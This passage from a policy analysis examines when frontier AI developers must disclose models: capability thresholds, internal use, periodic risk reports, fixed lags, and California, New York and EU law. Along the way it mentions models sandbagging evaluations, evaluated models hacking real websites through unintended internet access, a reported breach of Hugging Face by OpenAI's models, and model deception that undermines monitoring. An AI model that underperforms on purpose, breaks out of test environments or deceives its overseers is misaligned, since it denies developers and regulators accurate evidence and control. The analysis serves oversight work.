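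International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Pachocki's original proposal did not specify what a developer would have to achieve before passing a limit, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. A disclosure rule could omit the first of these but would still need to specify who verifies.

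### Uncertain results and saturated tests

Tests often leave a company unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, partly because the thresholds are vaguely defined. For example, nobody has specified how many systems count as "many" in OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, or how well defended they must be. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem across the industry. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it will accept, and policies often used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions.

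Tests also stop being informative when models get everything right. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. The new test gave OpenAI a meaningful comparison, but the company had built and scored it itself.

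The obvious repair for uncertain results is a duty to report when a company can't rule out that a model has reached a level. How much doubt should be enough depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the level, F the cost of a false alarm and L the cost of failing to warn when the ability is real. Disclosure is then worthwhile when:

p > F ÷ (F + L)

If a missed warning does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should disclose once the probability reaches 10%. Waiting until it is 90% sure would make sense only if a false alarm did nine times as much harm as a missed warning. No company can calculate this probability precisely, but the formula shows why requiring near-certainty is hard to defend for abilities that could cause severe harm.

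A rule could automatically treat a perfect score as not ruling out the next level. The company would then have to build a harder test or give notice. This would cover Astra's result on ExploitBench without requiring anyone to judge what 100% meant.

Companies can also start to apply a "cannot rule out" standard routinely. In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. If that had triggered a formal notice for each model, readers would have learned little from the notices. To keep them useful, the rule could require the company to confirm or withdraw its finding by a fixed date and give its evidence. OpenAI took 25 days to do this for Astra. Greenblatt has suggested combining a capability threshold with a delay, which would also leave time for deeper tests.

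### Thresholds that companies can rewrite

A trigger based on a company's own safety plan changes whenever the company changes the plan. OpenAI's first framework had a "medium" level, and METR records that o1-preview and o1-mini reached it for biological threats because they could help experts with operational planning. In April 2025 OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no practical part in its safety work. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a category for further research. Under the Ball and Kokotajlo rule, OpenAI would no longer have had to give notice about any of these.

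The consequences of reaching a level can also change. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. The new framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections, but it would have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

Some revisions are sensible. Thresholds written in 2023 may describe the risks of 2026 poorly, and in 2025 the company listed its changes and gave reasons for them. But Stelling and colleagues note that when companies revise a policy without listing and explaining the changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether the changes improve or weaken it.

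A disclosure rule could limit the damage by requiring a company to apply both its old and new thresholds for a year after any revision. A company that removed a level just before a model reached it would then still have to give notice. Legislators could go further and have a government body set the definitions instead of companies. METR recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, lead the creation of formal standards for how and when developers measure dangerous abilities. The agency would need help from government specialists, because tests for nuclear or chemical weapons skills can involve classified information. Common definitions would also make companies' notices comparable, though a government body would probably update the definitions more slowly than models improve.

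### The incentive not to test

A disclosure duty that starts when a company finds a capability gives the company a reason not to look for it. Disclosure may bring scrutiny from regulators, bad press and questions from customers, and it may help rivals. A finding can also delay the company's work, as when OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections. A company could postpone these consequences by running fewer tests, or running them later, without breaking a rule that depends on what it "first observes".

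Existing policies can leave developers discretion over when and how thoroughly they test. OpenAI chooses whether a possible risk justifies testing a particular version during development, unless the model is headed for release or is a major internal agent. METR found in December 2025 that only seven of the twelve policies it reviewed included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. Magic and xAI had capability thresholds but no such commitment, so a weak test could have left either company with nothing to report.

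Scheduled testing is the most direct fix. A rule could require tests at the end of pre-training, before internal use begins and every three months while the model remains in use. Some of these tests would add little work for a company like OpenAI, which already evaluates its models and safeguards before internal and external deployment. Earlier testing also has safety benefits. METR points out that the later a developer learns of an unexpected dangerous ability, the longer that ability may go unsecured.

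The other fix is to place the burden of proof on the developer. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, a company that had not tested a model for a dangerous ability would have to give the same notice as one with ambiguous results. A company could avoid giving notice only by producing evidence that the model lacked the ability, so developers would no longer benefit from not testing. To limit paperwork, the rule could exempt models clearly weaker than one the company had already tested.

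This would still leave companies with a reason to run easy tests. The rule would therefore have to specify how thorough testing must be, for example by requiring companies to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests and to give it the best available tools, as OpenAI says it already does. A model might also deliberately perform badly, which OpenAI's framework calls sandbagging. The framework suggests testing in a way that overcomes this or assuming a cautious upper estimate of the model's abilities. A disclosure rule could use the same estimate to decide whether a notice is due.

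Testing on fixed dates would also produce results when no model had crossed a threshold. If companies had to publish those results, the public could track a capability as it increased, and the duty to disclose would depend partly on the testing schedule.

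## Periodic reports and fixed lags

A rule can put publication, as well as testing, on a fixed schedule, so that a report is due every few months regardless of what the company has launched or found. Greenblatt prefers this arrangement and objects to triggers at both release and the start of internal use.

### Greenblatt's quarterly proposal

Greenblatt would have companies publish safety information every quarter or, as a second choice, within a set period after each public release, such as a month. Under either option, a launch does not have to wait for the document. A company that finishes a quarterly report late may face criticism, but it can still sell its new model, so managers have less reason to hurry the safety staff.

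A fixed date also reveals less to rivals. If a company has to send a notice whenever it reaches a milestone, rivals can tell from the notice's arrival that it has reached one. The timing of a report that comes out every March doesn't reveal this, although its contents may.

Quarterly reports on public models alone would miss models that companies use only internally. Greenblatt would therefore have the next quarterly report also cover any model that is clearly more capable than the public ones and has been in internal use for longer than some unspecified period. To reduce the burden, the rule could apply only to models above an absolute level of capability, if outsiders trust the process for deciding which models are above it. He also considered covering only models that are far ahead of public ones, but thinks companies could stretch that definition without being blatant.

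He would let companies delay disclosing this information too, so that they have more time to work out what to disclose and are less likely to give away a coming release. He would accept a delay of several months, as long as AI development had not become dramatically faster.

Exemptions, reporting intervals and permitted delays add up. Suppose the rule exempts the first two months of internal use, the next quarterly report is three months away, and the company may withhold the information for two more months. Outsiders could then learn about the model as late as seven months after staff began using it.

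A plain calendar rule also involves a wait. Let T be the time between reports, and c the time between a report's cut-off date and its publication. For a model that enters internal use at a random moment:

longest wait = T + c

average wait = T/2 + c

If a developer publishes a quarterly report that is current on the day it appears, the longest wait between an event and its disclosure is three months, and the average is six weeks. If it reports every six months with a cut-off one month before publication, the longest wait is seven months and the average is four months.

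### Last quarter's model as evidence about the next

A model can enter use the day after a report comes out, so periodic reports can't guarantee that outsiders see a safety argument before the risk begins. Greenblatt proposes treating the report on an earlier model as evidence about later ones. He notes that the previous version of Anthropic's policy worked this way in effect. It required stronger security only after Anthropic decided, as part of a release, that a model had reached a certain level, although someone could have stolen the weights at any time since training.

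The inference is sound only if models improve gradually and the company's safeguards have a margin. Suppose the safeguards are adequate for models with time horizons up to m times that of the last model reported. Just before the next report comes out, the newest evidence is T + c months old. If the time horizon doubles every D months, the safeguards still hold when:

2^((T + c)/D) ≤ m

Greenblatt recommends a six-month margin. A quarterly report with a one-month cut-off uses up at most four months of it, but a six-monthly report with the same cut-off can use up seven, which exceeds the margin.

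A margin that looks adequate can also run out early if progress speeds up. Safeguards built to last six months at a seven-month doubling time would last only about 3.4 months if the doubling time fell to four months, so a quarterly report with a one-month cut-off would no longer be frequent enough. Greenblatt says reports would have to become more frequent if AI began to automate much of AI research, because a six-month margin would then be infeasible.

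Developers also struggle to measure the margin. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer between the scale of a tested model and the scale at which a model might become dangerous. In a review of its first year under the policy, on a page it still maintains (Anthropic, 2026), the company said that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. Its techniques couldn't give confident predictions, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal while abilities improved smoothly with scale, but accepted that it might need numerical predictions later.

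Improvement since then has not always been smooth. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview 19 days after the company released Claude Opus 4.6. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) judges the jump between the two to be worth several release cycles. A safety report on Opus 4.6 would have been poor evidence about the model staff were using later that month.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

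Anthropic's policy, for example, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, each report must cover Anthropic's models and conduct up to a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication.

Anthropic's periodic reports cover all of its public models. They cover an internal model only if Anthropic judges that it could pose significantly greater risks than models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research. Anthropic can choose to include others.

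In each report, Anthropic must also explain how it decided to put in-scope models into internal use since the last report, and whether those decisions still look reasonable. It must discuss any noteworthy changes to the safeguards it described last time. A system card describes one model around the time of its launch, so it is a poor place to review earlier decisions.

Anthropic has kept to the schedule so far, though it has only had to do so once. In its first report, from February 2026, Anthropic said it expected to publish every three to six months. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the second report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July. The policy behind the reports took effect on 24 February. If the first report appeared no earlier than that, the second followed at most 171 days later, about ten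 days before the six-month limit. Anthropic used the full 30 days allowed between the end of the coverage period and publication.

Anthropic added the 30-day allowance to the policy on 8 July, a week before the coverage date, explaining that it wanted the reports to be thorough without having to include very recent changes at short notice. thezvi remarks that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

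#### What the August report added

The August report disclosed a model that a release trigger would have missed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff heavily use an internal model called Model 2 for coding, generating data and agentic work. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them.

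Model 2's lead depends on the measure. On one capability index in the report, it is only 1.5 points ahead of the next model, which thezvi equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. The coverage of the report doesn't say when staff began using Model 2, so outsiders can't work out how long they waited to hear of it.

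Some of the disclosures did not concern a new model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic reported that over eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. A trigger tied to a model's release, first use or abilities would probably not have required this disclosure. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This change is easier to see in two reports that rate the same risk than it would be in a series of system cards for different models.

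A fixed reporting schedule makes a company disclose what it knows, but doesn't make it look for problems. thezvi points out that during one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its past tests. He still withdrew his initial scepticism about the reports, because Anthropic had revealed a good deal that it didn't have to, some of it alarming.

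#### Why every six months

Anthropic's experience casts some doubt on the idea that a fixed schedule prevents rushed work. Its original policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late and said the extra time had produced better results. It then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter one had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. Greenblatt's quarterly reports could bring back the same problem, unless companies ran quick tests each quarter and thorough ones twice a year.

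Writing a report also takes time. Anthropic (2025) published a pilot report on whether its summer 2025 models might take harmful actions on their own. It covered evidence up to 20 August, and the company finalised it on 26 October, 67 days later. Anthropic's present limit is 30 days, less than half as long.

Outside reviewers need time after publication too. On 8 May, about ten weeks after the policy took effect, METR (2026) published its review of the February report's section on automated research. With quarterly reports, a review that slow would come out only a few weeks before the next report. Anthropic's policy now asks reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report, but it requires a review only in limited circumstances. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic that can request a review, had not requested one for the August report.

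Besides periodic reports, Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than every model it has publicly analysed. Between its two periodic reports, Anthropic also published a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, when only staff and selected partners could use the model. In it, Anthropic assessed whether the model might act on its own in ways that contribute to serious harm.

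The 30 days run from Anthropic's own determination, so the company has some control over when they start. If it had made that determination about Mythos Preview on the first day of internal use, the current rule would have set a deadline of 26 March 2026, 12 days before the announcement. If it had taken two weeks to decide, the deadline would have fallen after the announcement.

### Disclosure deadlines and caps on internal use

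Anthropic's 30-day rule is a fixed lag, a type of disclosure deadline that people often confuse with a cap on how long a model may stay internal. A 90-day disclosure deadline requires a company to tell outsiders about a model by day 90 but lets it keep the model internal indefinitely, while a 90-day cap requires the company to release the model by day 90 or stop using it.

A disclosure deadline reduces secrecy but does not narrow the gap between a company's internal and public models. The public would know about Model 2 but still be unable to use it. A cap on the gap would narrow it, which is what the AI Futures Project wants. It suggests that companies release models close to automating AI research before using them for that research, which amounts to a cap of zero days. In a footnote, AI Futures Notes concedes that internal use may help a company judge whether a model's goals are safe,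 but prefers that the company learn this in lower-stakes settings than its own research.

A cap can force a developer into a bad choice. A 90-day cap on Mythos Preview would have expired on 25 May 2026, 15 days before Fable 5 was ready with added safeguards. Anthropic would have had to either release a model it had held back because of its hacking ability or stop its own staff from using it. The AI Futures Project would have accepted the release, since it tentatively thinks Anthropic should have launched Mythos soon after training it. Its post also describes an opposite strategy, in which developers keep the gap wide so that defenders always have better tools than attackers. The group grants that this might be best against misuse in the near term, but expects it to be expensive, hard to sustain and dangerous if public abilities later made a large jump.

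Companies could also evade a cap by replacing a model on day 89 with a slightly different one. Anthropic's many exploratory versions show how easy this would be. A cap based on capability would be harder to evade, because it would require a company to always offer the public a model at least as good as the one its staff were using 90 days earlier.

The proposals with a stated or implied time limit range from release before internal use to a wait of several months.

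| Proposal | What starts the clock | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Notes | Use in AI research of a model nearly or fully able to automate it | None: the company releases the model to the public first |
| Stix and colleagues | Internal use | None: staff and selected government bodies get a system card first |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | Internal use of a riskier system that undermines the last report | 14 days |
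| Anthropic, current policy | A finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks | 30 days |
| Charnock and colleagues | The previous set of benchmark scores | 90 days, or sooner after a major update to an internal model |
| Greenblatt | Extended internal use of a model clearly ahead of public ones | The next quarterly report, possibly plus a few months |

Only the AI Futures Project's proposal is a cap. The others also differ in what they ask for. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies report scores on a few public benchmarks relevant to AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, every 90 days by default. They chose a default interval because these tests are expensive and hard to run reliably, and argue that companies could manage it because they already publish such scores at launch. They concede that the best models may be close to saturating the benchmarks,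 in which case reports every 90 days would not show outsiders that a company's models were improving.

### When outsiders would hear of Model M

The next table applies each kind of rule to Model M's timeline. The last column assumes that the company never shared the model with anyone outside it.

| Rule | First disclosure | If Model M never left the company |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of internal use | Day 0 | Day 0 |
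| When the company records the threshold | Day 20 | Day 20 |
| At release, counting partner access | Day 45 | Never |
| 30 days after the company records the threshold | Day 50 | Day 50 |
| 60 days after the start of internal use | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Quarterly report, current when published | Between day 0 and about day 90 | Between day 0 and about day 90 |
| At general release | Day 120 | Never |
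| 30 days after general release | Day 150 | Never |

The 60-day lag halves the wait for disclosure if a company counts only general release as a trigger. It makes no difference if partner access already triggers disclosure, since partners get Model M on day 45. It would not have sped up disclosure of Mythos Preview either, because 60 days from the start of internal use was 25 April 2026, 18 days after Anthropic announced the model. Only a lag shorter than 42 days would have produced an earlier disclosure.

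Without a fixed lag, though, a model that never launches would never be disclosed. This suggests a way to answer companies' complaint that early disclosure spoils their launches. A lag slightly longer than the usual time from first internal use to launch would rarely affect an ordinary product, because the system card would come out first. It would mainly affect models that a company was holding back for safety, cost or competitive advantage, though outsiders would learn about those models late.

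### Choosing the length of a lag

One way to choose a lag is to decide how much improvement outsiders can afford not to know about. With a lag of L months, a company's internal models can advance for up to L months before anyone outside hears of it. If time horizons double every D months, the length of task grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in that time, by the same arithmetic as for the internal-public gap. To keep the undisclosed growth to a factor of k at most:

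L ≤ D × log₂(k)

For k = 1.5, log₂(k) is about 0.585. The lag can then be at most 4.1 months if horizons double every seven months, and 2.3 months if they double every four.

| Largest undisclosed growth | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.3 months | 1.3 months | 29 days |
| 1.5 times | 4.1 months | 2.3 months | 52 days |
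| 2 times | 7 months | 4 months | 89 days |

By the same formula, with a four-month doubling time, a 60-day lag allows growth of about 1.4 times and a 90-day interval about 1.7 times. A seven-month wait, which is possible under Anthropic's calendar, allows about 3.4 times, although the company's 30-day rule should catch the largest jumps earlier. A 90-day interval would keep growth within a limit of 1.5 times at the old seven-month doubling time but not at the newer four-month one.

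The choice of k is a judgement about risk. If a report on one model is to be evidence about the next, k should be no larger than m, the growth that the company's safeguards can handle. Legislators could write k into the law and have an agency recalculate the number of days each year, so that the deadline gets shorter when progress speeds up. But the agency would need a reliable estimate of the doubling time, and METR's current tasks are too short to measure the best models.

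The calculation treats progress as smooth, so it would have given no warning of a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It measures task length, but a model can gain a particular skill, such as finding unknown software flaws, without much change in that length. Published doubling times come mostly from released models, and internal progress may be faster. The calculation also counts time from the start of internal use, although a thief could steal the weights or the model could misbehave earlier, during training and testing.

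The formula also leaves out what anyone does with the information. A regulator that needs two months to react gains little from a lag that keeps growth to 1.5 times, because the models will have advanced again before it acts. A lag of a few weeks, however, may be too short for a company to write a careful account. Anthropic's pilot took 67 days, which would use up nearly all of the 2.3 months (about 70 days) that the formula allows at a four-month doubling time.

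Software security already uses fixed lags. Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws in widely used software, reports each flaw privately to the software's maker and normally allows 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, it allows seven days. The deadline is credible because Project Zero has the information and can publish it without the maker's consent. With an internal AI model, usually only the developer has the information, so a missed deadline may go unnoticed. The waiting period also achieves less, because a company that keeps using a model can only improve the controls around it, whereas a software maker can remove the flaw.

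The shorter deadline for flaws that attackers are already exploiting would be easier to copy. A rule could allow 60 days for an ordinary internal model, but only ten days once the company records that the model has reached a capability threshold. For Model M, that would move the first disclosure from day 60 to day 30, before partners had access.

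## When California, New York and the European Union require disclosure

California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose information publicly when they release a model and to report periodically to the state. New York has adopted most of the same text. The EU's AI Act requires a notice much earlier, often during training, but it is unclear whether internal use alone brings a model under the Act.

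### California's public report

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties relevant here fall on a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Brookings Institution estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the law.

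Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. The basic report gives facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Only large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. A system card with this information meets the requirement.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape control. The definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so an unreleased model can pose such a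 risk.

Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. General availability isn't part of the definition, so a company can't postpone its report by calling a product a preview. If SB 53 had been in force in March 2025 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had met the computing threshold, Google would have had to report on launch day, 22 days before it published its model card.

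A limited release normally triggers disclosure too. Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software, which is a use by third parties. But the law makes an exception for access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model. A company could describe its first forty customers as testers, and the statute doesn't specify whether the exception depends on the developer's purpose or the customers' purpose.

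The statute also does not define "third party". On a literal reading, a developer that lets an outside firm use an unreleased model for routine office work has deployed it and must publish a report, though the developer would probably argue that a contractor working on its behalf is not a third party. By contrast, definitions based on exclusive use leave a loophole, because sharing a model with one outside firm could free the developer from disclosure.

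Changes to an existing model trigger a new report only if the result is "substantially modified". Each large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it determines this, so the company largely decides which updates require a new report.

Distillation creates another gap. Suppose a company trains a very large model, keeps it internal, and sells a smaller model trained on its outputs. The law counts computing power used to modify "a preceding foundation model", but doesn't specify whether the smaller model's total includes the computing power used to train the larger one. If it doesn't, the smaller model could fall below 10^26 operations and need no report, and the larger one would need none because the company never deployed it.

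### California's confidential summary

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer chooses another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing. The schedule doesn't need the office's approval, and the law doesn't define "reasonable". Six months might qualify, since Anthropic already publishes its Risk Reports at intervals of up to six months.

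This duty applies to assessments the developer has made. The duty to make them comes from a different part of the law, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it assesses and manages risks from internal use. A developer whose framework called for one such assessment a year could have nothing new to summarise in three of the four quarters.

The framework must also describe how the company reviews its assessments before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". The law therefore treats extensive internal use as a decision that needs a review, but it doesn't require the company to tell anyone when it makes that decision.

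A quarterly schedule starting on the law's first day would have made a summary due around 1 April 2026, five weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began and six days before the model's announcement. The summary would have given the state early notice only if Anthropic had finished assessing the model's internal use by then. OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, so the quarterly summary is the only routine report under SB 53 that could have covered it.

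A company with little revenue can avoid both duties. A well-funded laboratory that trained a model above the threshold, sold nothing and used the model only for its own research would not have to provide a summary, because it would not be a large developer, or a transparency report, because it would have deployed nothing. Anthropic's 2025 proposal included an alternative cut-off of around $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, which would have covered such a company. The earlier text of SB 53 relied on computing power alone.

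The public can't see whether companies have filed. The law exempts the summaries from California's Public Records Act, and the office's annual report, which starts in 2027, must cover safety incidents but need not include internal-use summaries. A large developer that fails to file faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of the revenue that qualifies it as a large developer. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to enforce the law, so a watchdog such as the Midas Project can complain but can't bring a case under it.

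### How internal-use assessments became confidential

An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publish on their websites any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July. The committee's analysis for its 11 September hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of this duty among changes made to address opponents' concerns.

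| | Bill in July 2025 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer discloses | The assessment itself, with permitted redactions | A summary |
| Who receives it | The public | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| When | On a schedule in days that the developer sets in its safety protocol | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets |

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it. Anthropic supported it. According to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), legislators amended the text on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September, and the Assembly passed it by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September. The September analysis warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

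The legislature says it keeps assessments of internal use secret because they may contain information that "could threaten public safety" if the public saw them. The July bill already addressed part of this concern by letting developers redact trade secrets and details that affected cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they described and justified each redaction.

Confidentiality may still give the state better information than a duty to publish would have. SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents they publish, but it does not give that permission for the summaries they send to the office. A summary can therefore include security details that a developer would have redacted from a public document. The new text also added a default interval of three months, while the July bill had left the schedule entirely to the developer.

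However, the committee's argument for disclosure fits the July version better. In its September analysis, the committee recalls that tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, and argues that AI developers should disclose risks up front. It adds that the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment. Under the final text, the public learns what a company found only if the company deploys the model, though one state office may learn of risks that emerge earlier.

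### Incidents and changes of policy

Two other events require disclosure in California, whether or not the company has released a model. One is a material change to a large developer's safety framework, after which the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. OpenAI gave its reasons voluntarily when it dropped the "medium" level from its framework in April 2025, but a large developer making the same change today would be required to publish them.

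The other trigger is a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. An incident can involve an internal model, and the reporting form must include a question about whether it did.

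The definition of an incident narrowed during drafting. Under the July draft, the theft of a model's weights would have been reportable on its own. Under the enacted law, theft counts only if it results in death, bodily injury, or harm large enough to meet the law's definition of catastrophe. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal the weights of a company's best unreleased model, and the company would have no duty under this provision to tell California unless the theft caused such harm.

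Loss of control also counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer can count without physical harm, but only if the model uses it to undermine controls or monitoring, does so in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to produce the deception. The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models would probably have to meet this definition of deception to be reportable, unless it did damage on a scale that nobody has reported. OpenAI could argue that breaking out of a test environment is not deception.

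### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected at the time that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and said she had agreed on changes with the legislature. She signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

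The amendments to New York's RAISE Act replaced much of its original text with language from California's law, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. They mostly narrowed the law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that they cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original level, which leaves $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But they also added a duty to send the regulator summaries of the risks from internal use, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out.

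The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) now has the same computing threshold, revenue threshold and definition of "deploy" as California's law, and it requires the same transparency report. It still differs in several ways that affect when outsiders learn about a model.

- The summary of internal-use risk goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any schedule other than three months. A developer can't choose a longer interval on its own.
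- A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened, or of learning enough to reasonably believe so. California allows 15 days.
- A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. It renews the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.
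- The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements through regulation. California's law gives the Office of Emergency Services no similar power, so a change to its triggers would normally need new legislation.

The disclosure statement has the earliest trigger in either state because it applies to development itself. But it covers only the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. The office will publish a list of companies that have filed. From that list, the public could learn that a secretive laboratory had more than $500 million in revenue and a frontier model, but not what the model could do.

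New York's drafters also seem to have copied a cross-reference without adjusting it. The law exempts the reports on internal use required by section 1421 from public-records requests, but section 1422 is the one that requires them. The office must still provide a confidential way to submit the summaries, so a court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended. A journalist seeking a summary could still argue that the exemption doesn't cover it.

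The act covers only models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. Models sold nationwide will almost certainly meet this test. For an internal model, the answer may depend on whether any of the company's staff in New York use it.

### The EU's notice based on training compute

California and New York use computing power to decide which developers the law covers, while the EU's AI Act also uses it to trigger a notification requirement. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two states. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it.

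The second condition matters most for smaller models. If a training run uses computing power at a steady rate, it crosses the threshold after:

days to cross = length of the run × (threshold ÷ total operations)

A 90-day training run of 3 × 10^26 operations crosses 10^25 after three days, and one of 1.2 × 10^25 crosses it after 75 days. If the company planned the size of the run in advance, it knew from the start that the run would cross 10^25, so in either case the deadline falls no later than two weeks into training.

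The United States briefly had a similar rule. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and what safety tests had found. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

A compute trigger is early and easy to apply, because a company knows how many chips it has booked. But at that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so the notice can't include test results. Better training methods can also produce a more capable model with the same computing power, so a fixed threshold becomes a poorer guide to capability over time.

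### The EU's report at market placement

Fuller information comes later, through the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which providers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act. A signatory sends the Commission's AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The signatory may take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

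The report covers some internal use. As Pistillo notes, a signatory must describe how it has used and expects to use the model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months. Neither American transparency report has to include this information. However, the AI Office receives it when the model reaches the market, which may be months after internal use began.

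The Code requires risk assessment throughout a model's life, and signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. A company may therefore have to assess a model during training but not send the full report until launch. If it never launches the model in the EU, the report may never be due, unless internal use counts as placing the model on the market.

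### Whether internal use brings a model under the AI Act

Under Article 2(1), the AI Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and to providers that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The duties to notify the Commission and report on systemic risk apply to models, so the dispute is about whether a company that only uses a model internally has placed it on the market.

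Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of Pistillo's memorandum, concludes that it usually has.

1. Staff seldom use a bare model. They use it through a system that includes an interface, tools and permissions.
2. Under Article 3(11), a company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
3. Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, states that when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
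4. The duties for models therefore begin when staff start using the system.

On the contrary reading, a company that keeps its model in-house has not placed it on the market. This reading is based on the wording of Article 2(1), which applies "putting into service" to systems but not to models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

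Recital 97 also contains a passage that supports the contrary reading. It exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and that don't affect people's rights. A model that drafts office memos would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether one that writes the training code for the company's next product would, since these companies make their products by building models.

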